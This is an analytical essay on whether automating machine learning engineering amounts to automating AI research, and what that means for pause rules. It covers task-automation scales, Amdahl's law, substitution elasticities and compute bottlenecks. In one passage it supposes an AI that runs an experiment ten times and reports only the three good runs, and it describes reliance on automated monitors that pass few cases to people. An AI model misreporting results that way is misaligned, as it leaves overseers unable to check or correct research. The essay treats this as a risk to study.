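# Whether automating machine learning engineering should count as automating AI research

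## Engineering, research execution and the choice of research direction

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems, from choosing questions to training and testing models. AI companies increasingly use their existing systems to do it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own Claude models. Some proposals would slow or pause AI development once AI can do AI research by itself. People writing such proposals have to decide how to treat a system that writes, debugs and runs the experiments while people still choose what to study. The system does most of the visible work of research, but whether it has automated research depends on how important the remaining work is.

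### One project from start to finish

Suppose a team is training a language model to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A researcher notices that the model always solves some problems and never solves others. It learns little from either kind, because there are no correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem to compare. She proposes leaving those problems out.

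Before anyone writes code, the team has to decide whether the idea is worth a few weeks of work and a share of the computing cluster that could go to a dozen other ideas. If it is, somebody has to design a test. The obvious one is to train a small model with and without the filter, repeat each version several times from different random starting points, and compare scores on problems that neither version has seen. But this comparison can mislead, because finding out which problems are too easy also takes computing power. If both versions get the same number of training steps, the filtered one uses more compute in total.

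An engineer then writes the filter, connects it to the training code and works out why the program crashes when the filter removes every problem in a batch. Somebody starts the runs on the cluster, watches the training curves and restarts a run after a machine fails. The filtered version scores two points higher on average, but repeated runs of the same version differ by nearly as much. Somebody works out the uncertainty, checks whether the gain comes from only one type of problem, and writes up the results.

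The team now has to choose again. It can run more repeats, test the filter on a much larger model, try a gentler filter, or drop the idea. The choice depends on whether the team believes a gain of only two points will survive in a larger model, and on what else it could do with the compute.

Machine learning (ML) engineering means writing, debugging and running the code for training and experiments, and keeping the infrastructure working. Research execution includes this engineering as well as running the experiments and analysing their results, for a question that someone else has chosen. Direction-setting means deciding which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon a line of work. In the maths project, direction-setting took perhaps two meetings, one at the start and one at the end.

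### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

A real AI company runs many such projects at once, along with much work that the maths example leaves out. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tried to list all of this work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each, which economists use to study automation. O\*NET itself is too coarse to list this work in detail. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an engineer does.

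Epoch AI compiled more than sixty narrower tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The maths project passed through all six. For example, Decide covered choosing the filter over rival ideas, Design covered planning a fair comparison, Build covered writing the filter, and Communicate covered the write-up.

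Epoch AI doesn't say which of the categories are engineering, but Build and Run fit the definition best. Run covers more than a small experiment would involve. Its three subcategories are monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping the company's models working for the public. The last is certainly engineering, but nobody learns how to train a better model from it. Build, Run and Analyze together come close to research execution, and most direction-setting happens in Decide. Design is harder to place, because planning an experiment involves both routine choices and choices that can make the project fail. Communicate may matter least because, as Epoch AI points out, AI systems might not need to write memos if they can pass findings to each other in other ways.

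Each task also gets an Automation Level, a rating from AL0 to AL5 of how much of the task current AI does.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | All of the task |
| AL1 | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing text | The task, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
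| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
| AL5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

In September 2026 Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale for an index of its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, and at AL5 on none of what the company measured. A single share like that doesn't show which tasks make it up. A system could reach AL5 on every task in Build and Run but stay at AL1 throughout Decide, and its summary figure would look much like that of a system that was moderately good at everything, even though the difference between them matters a great deal for a pause rule.

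The meaning of AL5 also varies somewhat. Under Epoch AI's rubric, it applies to one task at a time, so an AI that keeps a cluster running unaided is at AL5 for that task. Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, is much closer to doing the whole job, because an AL5 system would find the problem, decide how to address it, and build, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

Epoch AI made the ratings itself and calls them "quite subjective". It also warns that the list describes how people do AI research now. Future systems might make progress in a very different way, and a count of automated tasks would then not capture that progress.

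### Research taste

Research taste is the judgement that makes one researcher's choice of problems and experiments more productive than another's. Researchers rely on it when there is no obvious way to look up or calculate the right answer. It matters because experiments use scarce computing power, and a researcher with good taste learns more from the same number of runs.

Research taste comes in two kinds. Strategic taste is for choosing the problem, and tactical taste is for designing experiments and interpreting the results. A researcher can have either without the other, and someone with only tactical taste will run well-designed experiments on problems that don't matter. In the maths project, strategic taste was the judgement that wasted training problems were worth working on, when the team could have collected better data or changed the size of the model. Tactical taste included noticing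 that the filter gets extra compute and suspecting that a two-point difference was noise.

Researchers recognised this division before the current systems existed. In 2024 interviews for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, participants distinguished high-level planning of research directions from detailed planning of experiments, and engineering prototypes from making an established system run faster. When asked about automation, though, every participant concentrated on software engineering tasks.

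Epoch AI's 2026 list divides the tasks that require taste more finely than the others because people disagree about them so much. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage that shapes a model for particular uses after it has learned from a large amount of text. The maths team's last meeting was about that decision.

### Where the line falls

People who write about automated AI research agree that some of the work is engineering and some is judgement, but they put the boundary in different places.

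Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, groups running experiments and analyzing results with engineering. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a hypothetical company where AI has automated "all research execution (including engineering, running experiments, and analyzing results)" and people remain in charge of the overall direction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder, which marks the full automation of coding at an AI company.

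A system that writes all the code, runs it, and reports that the maths filter gained two points, plus or minus two, does more than the Automated Coder. It has done everything on METR's list, and under Anthropic's division it has started doing research.

Part of the disagreement is only about words, because "analysing results" covers both calculating the difference between two sets of runs, with its uncertainty, and deciding whether to believe it. The definitions above count the calculation as execution and the decision as direction-setting. That division works in principle, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Whoever does the analysis chooses which plots to make and which odd run to throw out, and by the time the team meets, those choices have largely determined what it will believe.

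The rest of the disagreement arises because the work can be divided either into writing code and doing science or into choosing a goal and pursuing it. The second division applies within engineering as well as science. Anthropic illustrates this with how its employees' tasks change as they gain experience. Early on, they are given a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they are given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter, which is setting direction even though the work is engineering. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals in both engineering and research, but can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

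The second distinction is more useful for a pause rule, and it gives a clear case to test the rule on, which is a system that performs all research execution on questions people give it but never chooses the question. For example, someone asks it whether leaving out the easiest and hardest problems improves training. It writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses them and returns an answer. People decide whether to trust the answer and what to ask next. The system needs no strategic taste, but it does need a fair amount of tactical taste, because answering a research question requires settling the details of an experiment.

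A small-scale experiment came close to this division of labour, with people picking the problem and writing the scoring rubric while AI agents did the research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Anthropic writes that the agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The problem also suited this division of labour because it had a defined floor and ceiling, which few research questions have.

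### What "count as automating research" can mean

Whether a system that executes research but doesn't choose its direction should count as automating AI research depends on which of at least three senses of "count" people have in mind.

Automating AI research can mean that AI does the whole job. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In this sense, a system that automates machine learning engineering doesn't count, even if it becomes faster or cheaper, because people still supply the research questions.

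Automating AI research can also mean speeding up progress as much as if AI did the whole job. METR argues that automating all research execution could bring "massive increases in the rate of AI progress" even if people still chose the research direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. METR doesn't quantify this possibility. A smaller speed-up has probably happened already. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025. The article says METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, although human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,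 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A rule based on acceleration is also incomplete. Whoever writes it would have to pick a number for "as fast as full automation", because nobody has seen a fully automated AI company and so nobody knows how fast one would progress.

Finally, it can mean that people lose effective control of the process, which could happen even if they still formally choose the questions. Suppose the system runs the maths experiment ten times and reports only the three runs that went well. The team itself then decides to scale up a filter that doesn't work. When people choose directions based on analyses they can't check, their choices depend on what the system reports. If people interpret the results, as in Anthropic's description of research, they keep a check that disappears once AI does all the analysis.

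The volume of work makes checking harder. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software monitors check every action, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. Human control at Anthropic therefore already rests mostly on automated monitors. This alone doesn't show that anyone has lost control, because 50 well-chosen cases may be enough to catch the important problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats automated oversight as a partial remedy and leaves open whether it will be enough.

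A pause proposal has to choose among these meanings because the same company can meet one and not another. Anthropic itself writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If AI did everything at a laboratory, including choosing the questions, but the laboratory had so few chips that progress was very slow, it would trigger a rule based on AI doing the whole job but not one based on acceleration. A laboratory with plenty of chips, where people choose every question and AI does the rest, could be moving several times faster than before without ever triggering the first rule. Either laboratory could be well or badly supervised.

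Each rule also needs different evidence. A rule about the whole job needs something like Epoch AI's task ratings, a rule about acceleration needs a measure of progress over time, and a rule about control needs records of what people review and understand. Companies currently hold nearly all of this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public information on the subject as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

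The choice also affects how a pause could end. A pause that began because people could no longer follow the research can end once they can follow it again. But if it began because AI had become able to do the whole job, waiting won't make the AI less able, so the proposal needs some other condition for resuming research.

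## How much research speeds up when only its engineering is automated

A pause rule based on acceleration needs an estimate of how much faster research goes when AI does the engineering and people do everything else. A formula from computing can provide one, but research doesn't fit its assumptions exactly. Some of the mismatches make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so it works better as a starting point than as a forecast.

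### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes one unit of a researcher's time, and engineering makes up a share f of it. The rest takes 1 − f. An AI tool that makes the engineering s times faster cuts its time to f/s and leaves everything else alone, so the project now takes (1 − f) + f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it.

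If engineering takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the other 40% would remain, so research could go at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. If engineering takes 90% of the time, the same tool makes research about 5.3 times as fast, and the maximum is 10 times.

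Replacing a coding tool that makes engineering ten times faster with a perfect one adds little to the overall speed-up when f is 0.6 but nearly doubles it when f is 0.9. Once coding tools are good, the overall speed-up therefore depends mostly on f.

### How researchers spend their time

Good measurements of f are hard to find. The most detailed evidence is still Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with eight researchers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories. All eight expected engineering to be the main driver of automation over the next five years, although they disagreed about how far it would go. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports that they described choosing hypotheses and planning as vital but quick, while coding and debugging were just as necessary and took much longer. Senior people did less engineering themselves, mostly because they were managing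 others who did it.

Owen asked what would change if an AI agent could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model with a more efficient version, retraining the model and evaluating it. One participant answered that this would automate 60% of their time, and five of the eight broadly shared that view. The other three leaned towards a colleague's view that it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". These are eight people's recollections and guesses, from before coding agents were widely used. Owen suggested measuring researchers' time directly as the next step.

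Newer figures are not much more reliable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, assumes that researchers spent 50% of their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives an actual breakdown of hours, but only for one 80-hour project on generating exam questions, done outside the AI companies. Framing the problem took 10% of the researcher's time, and building and running the software pipeline took 52.5%. AI agents were already helping, so these figures don't show what the split would have been without them.

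Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would put f above 0.9. It gives this figure as part of an argument, without data, and counts more than coding as automatable. Coding alone may take 50% or 60% of a researcher's time, while research execution as a whole could take 90% or more. The two worked examples above therefore roughly describe two different systems, one close to the Automated Coder and the other the system that executes research on questions people give it.

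Automation also creates new work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) labelled screen recordings from 74 tasks in its trial. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and a larger share reviewing AI output, writing prompts and waiting. They also spent somewhat more time idle. The tools were much weaker than today's, but someone still has to instruct a better tool and decide whether to accept its work.

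If checking the AI's engineering takes a quarter as long as doing it by hand, the speed-up given by Amdahl's law falls from 2.2 to about 1.6 when f is 0.6, and from 5.3 to about 2.4 when f is 0.9. The loss is larger in the second case because the researcher has handed over more work and so has more to check. Four of Owen's participants pointed out in 2024 that inspecting unreliable work could cancel the benefit of automating it.

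### What people do with the time they save

Amdahl's law applies to one fixed job, but a researcher who no longer has to write code can start other projects. Suppose she spends 10% of a 40-hour week, or four hours, setting the direction of a single project and the rest carrying it out. If AI takes over all of the execution, she can spend the full 40 hours setting direction, which is enough for ten projects. If each contributes as much as the first did, her output rises tenfold.

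This is the same as the Amdahl ceiling for f = 0.9, because each project still takes four hours of her time whether the ten run side by side or one after another. If choosing research questions took only 10% of people's time to begin with, research output could increase as much as tenfold while people still choose every question. Someone writing a pause rule might miss this if they are reassured that people still make those choices.

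Running ten projects at once will usually produce less than ten times the progress of running one. A researcher picks her most promising idea first, so the tenth is probably worse. Some of the projects will overlap, and none can build on results that the others haven't produced yet. Economists represent this with an exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard model of innovation, which can be written so that the rate of discovery is proportional to research labour raised to a power λ. If λ = 1, returns are constant, and ten times the projects give ten times the progress. If λ = 0.5, they give the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times, and if λ = 0.75, about 5.6 times. The values 0.5 and 0.75 are only illustrations.

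Research can also speed up by more than the ceiling, because Amdahl's law holds only if every project needs engineering and judgement in fixed proportions. When engineering is automated, a team can do more of it to reduce the judgement it needs. For example, the team with the maths filter might have spent a day debating which of twelve versions to test. It could now test all twelve, provided it has the experiment compute, which the next section covers.

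Kwa uses a formula that allows for this. It includes a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. In the notation above, with s as the speed-up in coding per hour, a researcher's output rises by:

[f × s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 0, extra coding is useless without a matching increase in other work, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches s^f, where s is the coding speedup and f is the share of time spent on coding, so output can grow without limit as coding gets faster. If coding takes half of the time and a tool makes it ten times faster, output rises 1.8-fold under Amdahl's law and 3.2-fold when σ is 1.

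Kwa then asks which values of σ fit Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. If σ were 0 and coding had taken half of their time, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because the other half of their work would still have taken as long. If today's code is comparable to the old code, strict Amdahl's law is wrong for this company. Other values of σ fit, but each implies that staff use the saved time differently.

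| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The estimated rise in output is nearly the same in every row, but researchers spend their time very differently. In the top row, they spend less time coding and more on everything else, like the researcher who directs ten projects. In the bottom row, they code more than before because each hour of coding now achieves so much more. People whom AI frees from engineering therefore may not spend the time choosing research directions. Records of how Anthropic's staff divide their time would help determine which row is closest to reality.

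The comparison of old and new code is the weakest part of this estimate. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people may use it to build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same functionality, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2 times. His central estimate is 2.5 times. These figures are for a researcher's output. The pace of AI R&D rises less because it also depends on compute. By a rule of thumb Kwa borrows, a 2.83-fold rise in researchers' output speeds up R&D by about 1.8 times.

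### Acceleration without research taste

Anthropic writes that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". This is its response to the objection that choosing the right problems matters most and that AI can't do it. In Anthropic's account, people would spend most of their time setting direction, which is a small part of the work. Claude would handle the rest, so each person would steer far more work than before.

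The example of the researcher with ten projects shows that automating engineering could speed up research a great deal, but it doesn't show that the gains would compound. If direction-setting takes 9% of the work, handing over everything else makes research at most 11 times faster in the fixed-proportions case. A later model that is even better at the same tasks can't free any more of people's time, because they already spend all of it on direction-setting. For the gains to continue, better models would have to make each hour of human direction more productive, perhaps by screening out bad ideas or getting more from each experiment, which is possible but is an additional claim.

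Daniel Paleka expects AI without taste to accelerate research for a different reason. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, he argues that companies can gain a lot by combining people and AI so that researchers get results sooner. The AI would turn instructions into code, run experiments and fix minor problems, look for bugs and odd data, and alert researchers when a run goes wrong. Companies can train models for these tasks fairly directly, since many of the tasks have clear measures of success and researchers already do them on computers, where a company can record every step. Training a model to recognise a good research idea is much harder, because evidence that an idea was good arrives rarely and long after someone had it.

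Suppose each round of an investigation takes ten working days: one to decide what to test, six to write and debug the code, and three to run the experiment. If AI cuts the six days to 0.6, the round takes 4.6 days, and a researcher completes about 54 rounds in a working year instead of 25. This is the same 2.2-fold speed-up from Amdahl's law, applied to waiting time. Shorter rounds avoid one drawback of running many projects at once, because the researcher sees each round's result before planning the next.

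Paleka is right that testing whether AI can do a whole research project alone would miss this kind of acceleration. But his title is too strong, because an AI that can't be trusted to check for bugs or analyse results may not shorten the loop at all.

Both arguments depend on how much human attention each project needs. *KAYROS* (Rascoussier, 2026) gives an example from outside AI research. Rascoussier, a PhD student, had wanted for years to build a program for planning vehicle routes, and he built it in about 14 days, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He set the research direction, chose the algorithms and the claims to publish, and reviewed the work before release. By his own estimate, this still took him more than 100 hours, or over seven hours a day. AI greatly shortened the project, as Paleka would expect, but directing and reviewing it took up all his working time, so he could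 hardly have run ten such projects at once.

Direction-setting would probably also take more than four hours per project. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that people's work may shift towards checking that experiments are well designed and that AI ran them correctly. If that adds four hours per project, the researcher in the example can direct five projects rather than ten. With constant returns, her progress is then five times what it was before automation, and with λ = 0.5 it is about 2.2 times. Anthropic already reports that code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Choosing among them is direction-setting, so automating engineering can increase the amount of direction-setting a company needs.

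Some of this knowledge may be difficult to get without doing the engineering. One of Owen's participants argued that writing the code for a new experiment makes a researcher notice all the decisions in it, and that she needs to remember them when something goes wrong. If so, someone who never sees the code will take longer to interpret the results. AI could also do the reviewing and explaining, which would remove much of the bottleneck but give humans somewhat less control.

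### When acceleration sustains itself

A laboratory that becomes three times faster and stays there differs greatly from one that keeps getting faster because each model helps build a better one. In a post published alongside *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Paleka argues that an individual researcher's speed-up rarely leads to further gains in her own productivity. A laboratory's speed-up can, because the laboratory knows its bottlenecks and can train its next model to relieve them.

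Cunningham and eight other economists work out how strong this feedback must be to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up AI progress even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute do not grow. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. If a 1% rise in efficiency makes improvements arrive exactly 1% faster, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. Growth accelerates if the speedup is more than 1% and slows if it is less.

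Two feedback loops contribute to this response, and acceleration sustains itself when their strengths add up to more than 1. In the first loop, existing algorithms affect how easy the next improvement is to find. In most industries this loop alone falls well short of the threshold, because ideas get harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The strength of this loop is how much efficiency raises capability, multiplied by how much capability raises the rate of discovery.

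The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They also assume that efficiency has historically grown about as fast as research effort, with both roughly tripling each year. If one more ECI point makes research 15% more productive, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to about 1% more research effort, just enough to produce the next 1% gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

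The economists estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude increased their output fourfold, and the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Compounded over 16 points, 9% per point gives a factor of four. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

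The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The economists consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it covers people's work rather than research as a whole, so the true gain per point could be well below 9%. The estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5 times a year at small scale to 10 times a year. Using 10 instead of 3 lowers the requirement from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would then be enough, while a figure below 3 would raise the requirement. The gain per point may also have changed recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

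If a system automates only engineering, how much it speeds up research depends largely on whether human judgement holds back the second loop. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste among the bottlenecks that could weaken that loop, and Kwa's formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose again that coding took half of researchers' time, and that a new model doubles the coding speed-up from 10 to 20 times. Under strict Amdahl's law, researchers' output rises by only 5%, and the next doubling adds even less, so the loop soon stops. If σ is 1, every doubling adds 41%. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code favours values of 0.5 or more, which rules out the strict version but doesn't settle whether the gains shrink with each doubling.

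The feedback can also be strong for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If that process comes to need a tenth of the compute, the total falls by a factor of 1.8, and no further improvement to it can bring the factor above 2. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of a researcher's time. The economists expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, as when engineers make a model run faster, and less with the design of new architectures. A system that automates only engineering might therefore produce a burst of rapid progress that ends once the easily checked improvements run out.

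A very fast laboratory may therefore have no self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by defining a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. The number doesn't have to pass 1 at any particular level of capability, and it can do so before anyone sees progress speed up. Full automation doesn't guarantee that it will pass 1, since Cunningham and colleagues show that diminishing returns could still make progress fizzle out in a laboratory where AI does everything.

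A pause rule aimed at self-sustaining acceleration would need to track how much each new model adds to research productivity, but companies publish little that would help. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what companies spend on running AI for research, or how that compares with what they spend on staff and experiments.

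## Experiment compute and research taste as the limits on progress once coding is cheap

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote that automating most of the tasks in ML research and engineering would be enough for AI to transform the world, if it made AI progress many times faster. One reply was that this treats human labour as the main limit on research, when compute often matters more. The best results at the time on two well-known tests, one of maths and one of general knowledge, had come from training very large models with mostly familiar methods. Automating the human work on those projects wouldn't have made the training runs finish any sooner.

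A researcher who directs ten projects at once needs experiment compute for all ten, and if her company can't supply it, her experiments wait in a queue. How much this slows her down depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute.

### A formula for labour and compute

Suppose a company has an amount L of research labour and an amount K of experiment compute, and set both to 1 today. Economists often combine two inputs like these with the following formula:

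Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of progress, a is the weight on labour, and r describes how easily one input can replace the other. If r is , the two inputs replace each other perfectly. As r falls far below 0, progress comes to depend entirely on whichever input is scarcer. The parameter r is another way of expressing the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). Kwa's formula for coding uses σ for two kinds of labour, whereas r here applies to labour and compute.

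The table shows how many times faster progress goes when labour increases and compute stays the same, with a = 0.5.

| r | σ | 3 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

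When r is negative, progress has a ceiling, however much labour is added. But the value of r matters much less when labour rises only a little. Tripling labour speeds up progress by between 1.5 and 1.9 times in every row, while a thousandfold increase speeds it up by anything from 2 to 266 times. If AI automates only engineering, people's time for choosing research directions limits the growth in research labour, perhaps to between 2.5 and 10 times in the earlier examples. The dispute about r therefore matters most for a system that can choose research directions as well as do the engineering.

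### Why estimates of substitutability conflict

Most estimates of r come from other industries. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts economists' figures between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI has used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to r = −0.4, to argue that better software alone couldn't keep speeding up AI progress for long.

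*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace labour with compute. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the companies responded to prices. When staff become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that can't will keep the ratio about the same. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

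Their estimate of σ depends on what they count as the second input. If it is the raw amount of research compute, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour replace each other easily. If it is the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments. Under the formula above, ten times the labour would make progress about 4.6 times faster on the first estimate and no faster on the second.

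Both figures cover the same decade, when compute became much cheaper relative to staff and companies shifted so much spending towards it that it looks like a good replacement for labour. But their largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which is what we would expect if their staff couldn't make progress without them.

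Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. It also means that the same training figures appear on both sides of their regression, so the result depends almost entirely on how headcount changed.

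The evidence that compute and labour replace each other easily is also weaker than the estimate of 2.58 alone would imply. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, the estimate falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. When they use only data from 2020 onwards, it is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. They also point out that adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate so much if raw compute were the right measure, which is a reason to take the pessimistic version seriously.

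The weight a is uncertain too. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the company divided its money sensibly between the two, a would be about 0.41. But AI companies give much of their pay in shares, and Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up only 40% of the total. Counting the rest would raise a to about 0.64. With r at −0.2, the ceiling on progress is 14 times today's pace if a is 0.41 and about 160 times if a is 0.64.

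Forethought estimates that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute doesn't limit progress much until labour has grown enormously. An AI company can test ideas on small models and stop unpromising runs early, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn much by making tiny washing machines. Studies of manufacturing also typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, but automation could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude.

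Forethought also argues that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, that gain disappears if the company uses the same improvement to train a more capable flagship model, because near-frontier experiments then have to use more capable models too, and the company can run only as many as before. Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments can't be so important, because the number the world could run fell over the previous ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. That is a good argument against strict complementarity, although progress might have been faster with more of these experiments.

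Some of Forethought's argument doesn't apply to a system that only does engineering. Forethought expects a high ceiling partly because of better ideas for new algorithms and much better experimental designs, both of which require research taste. An engineering system could still make training code more efficient, watch for failing runs and write many small tests. But these are only part of what would let labour make up for scarce compute, so r is probably lower for engineering labour than for research labour in general.

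The question is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, notes that experiment compute could hold back AI progress but leaves a full account of its role to future research.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each person at their company. This would give the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for research would grow at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

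Most interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so even this much extra labour wouldn't speed progress up enormously. Together they estimated that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, with a great deal of uncertainty. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three. With a = 0.5, a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 2 times faster if r is about −1 and 20 times faster if r is about −0.07, so the interviews rule out very little of the disputed range.

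The researchers also disagreed widely about how much faster experimental work would go if the AI copies ran every experiment at the smallest useful scale. One said 5% and another said ten times. They explained that coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But some methods fail on small models and work on large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. A team testing it only on GPT-2 could have dropped it.

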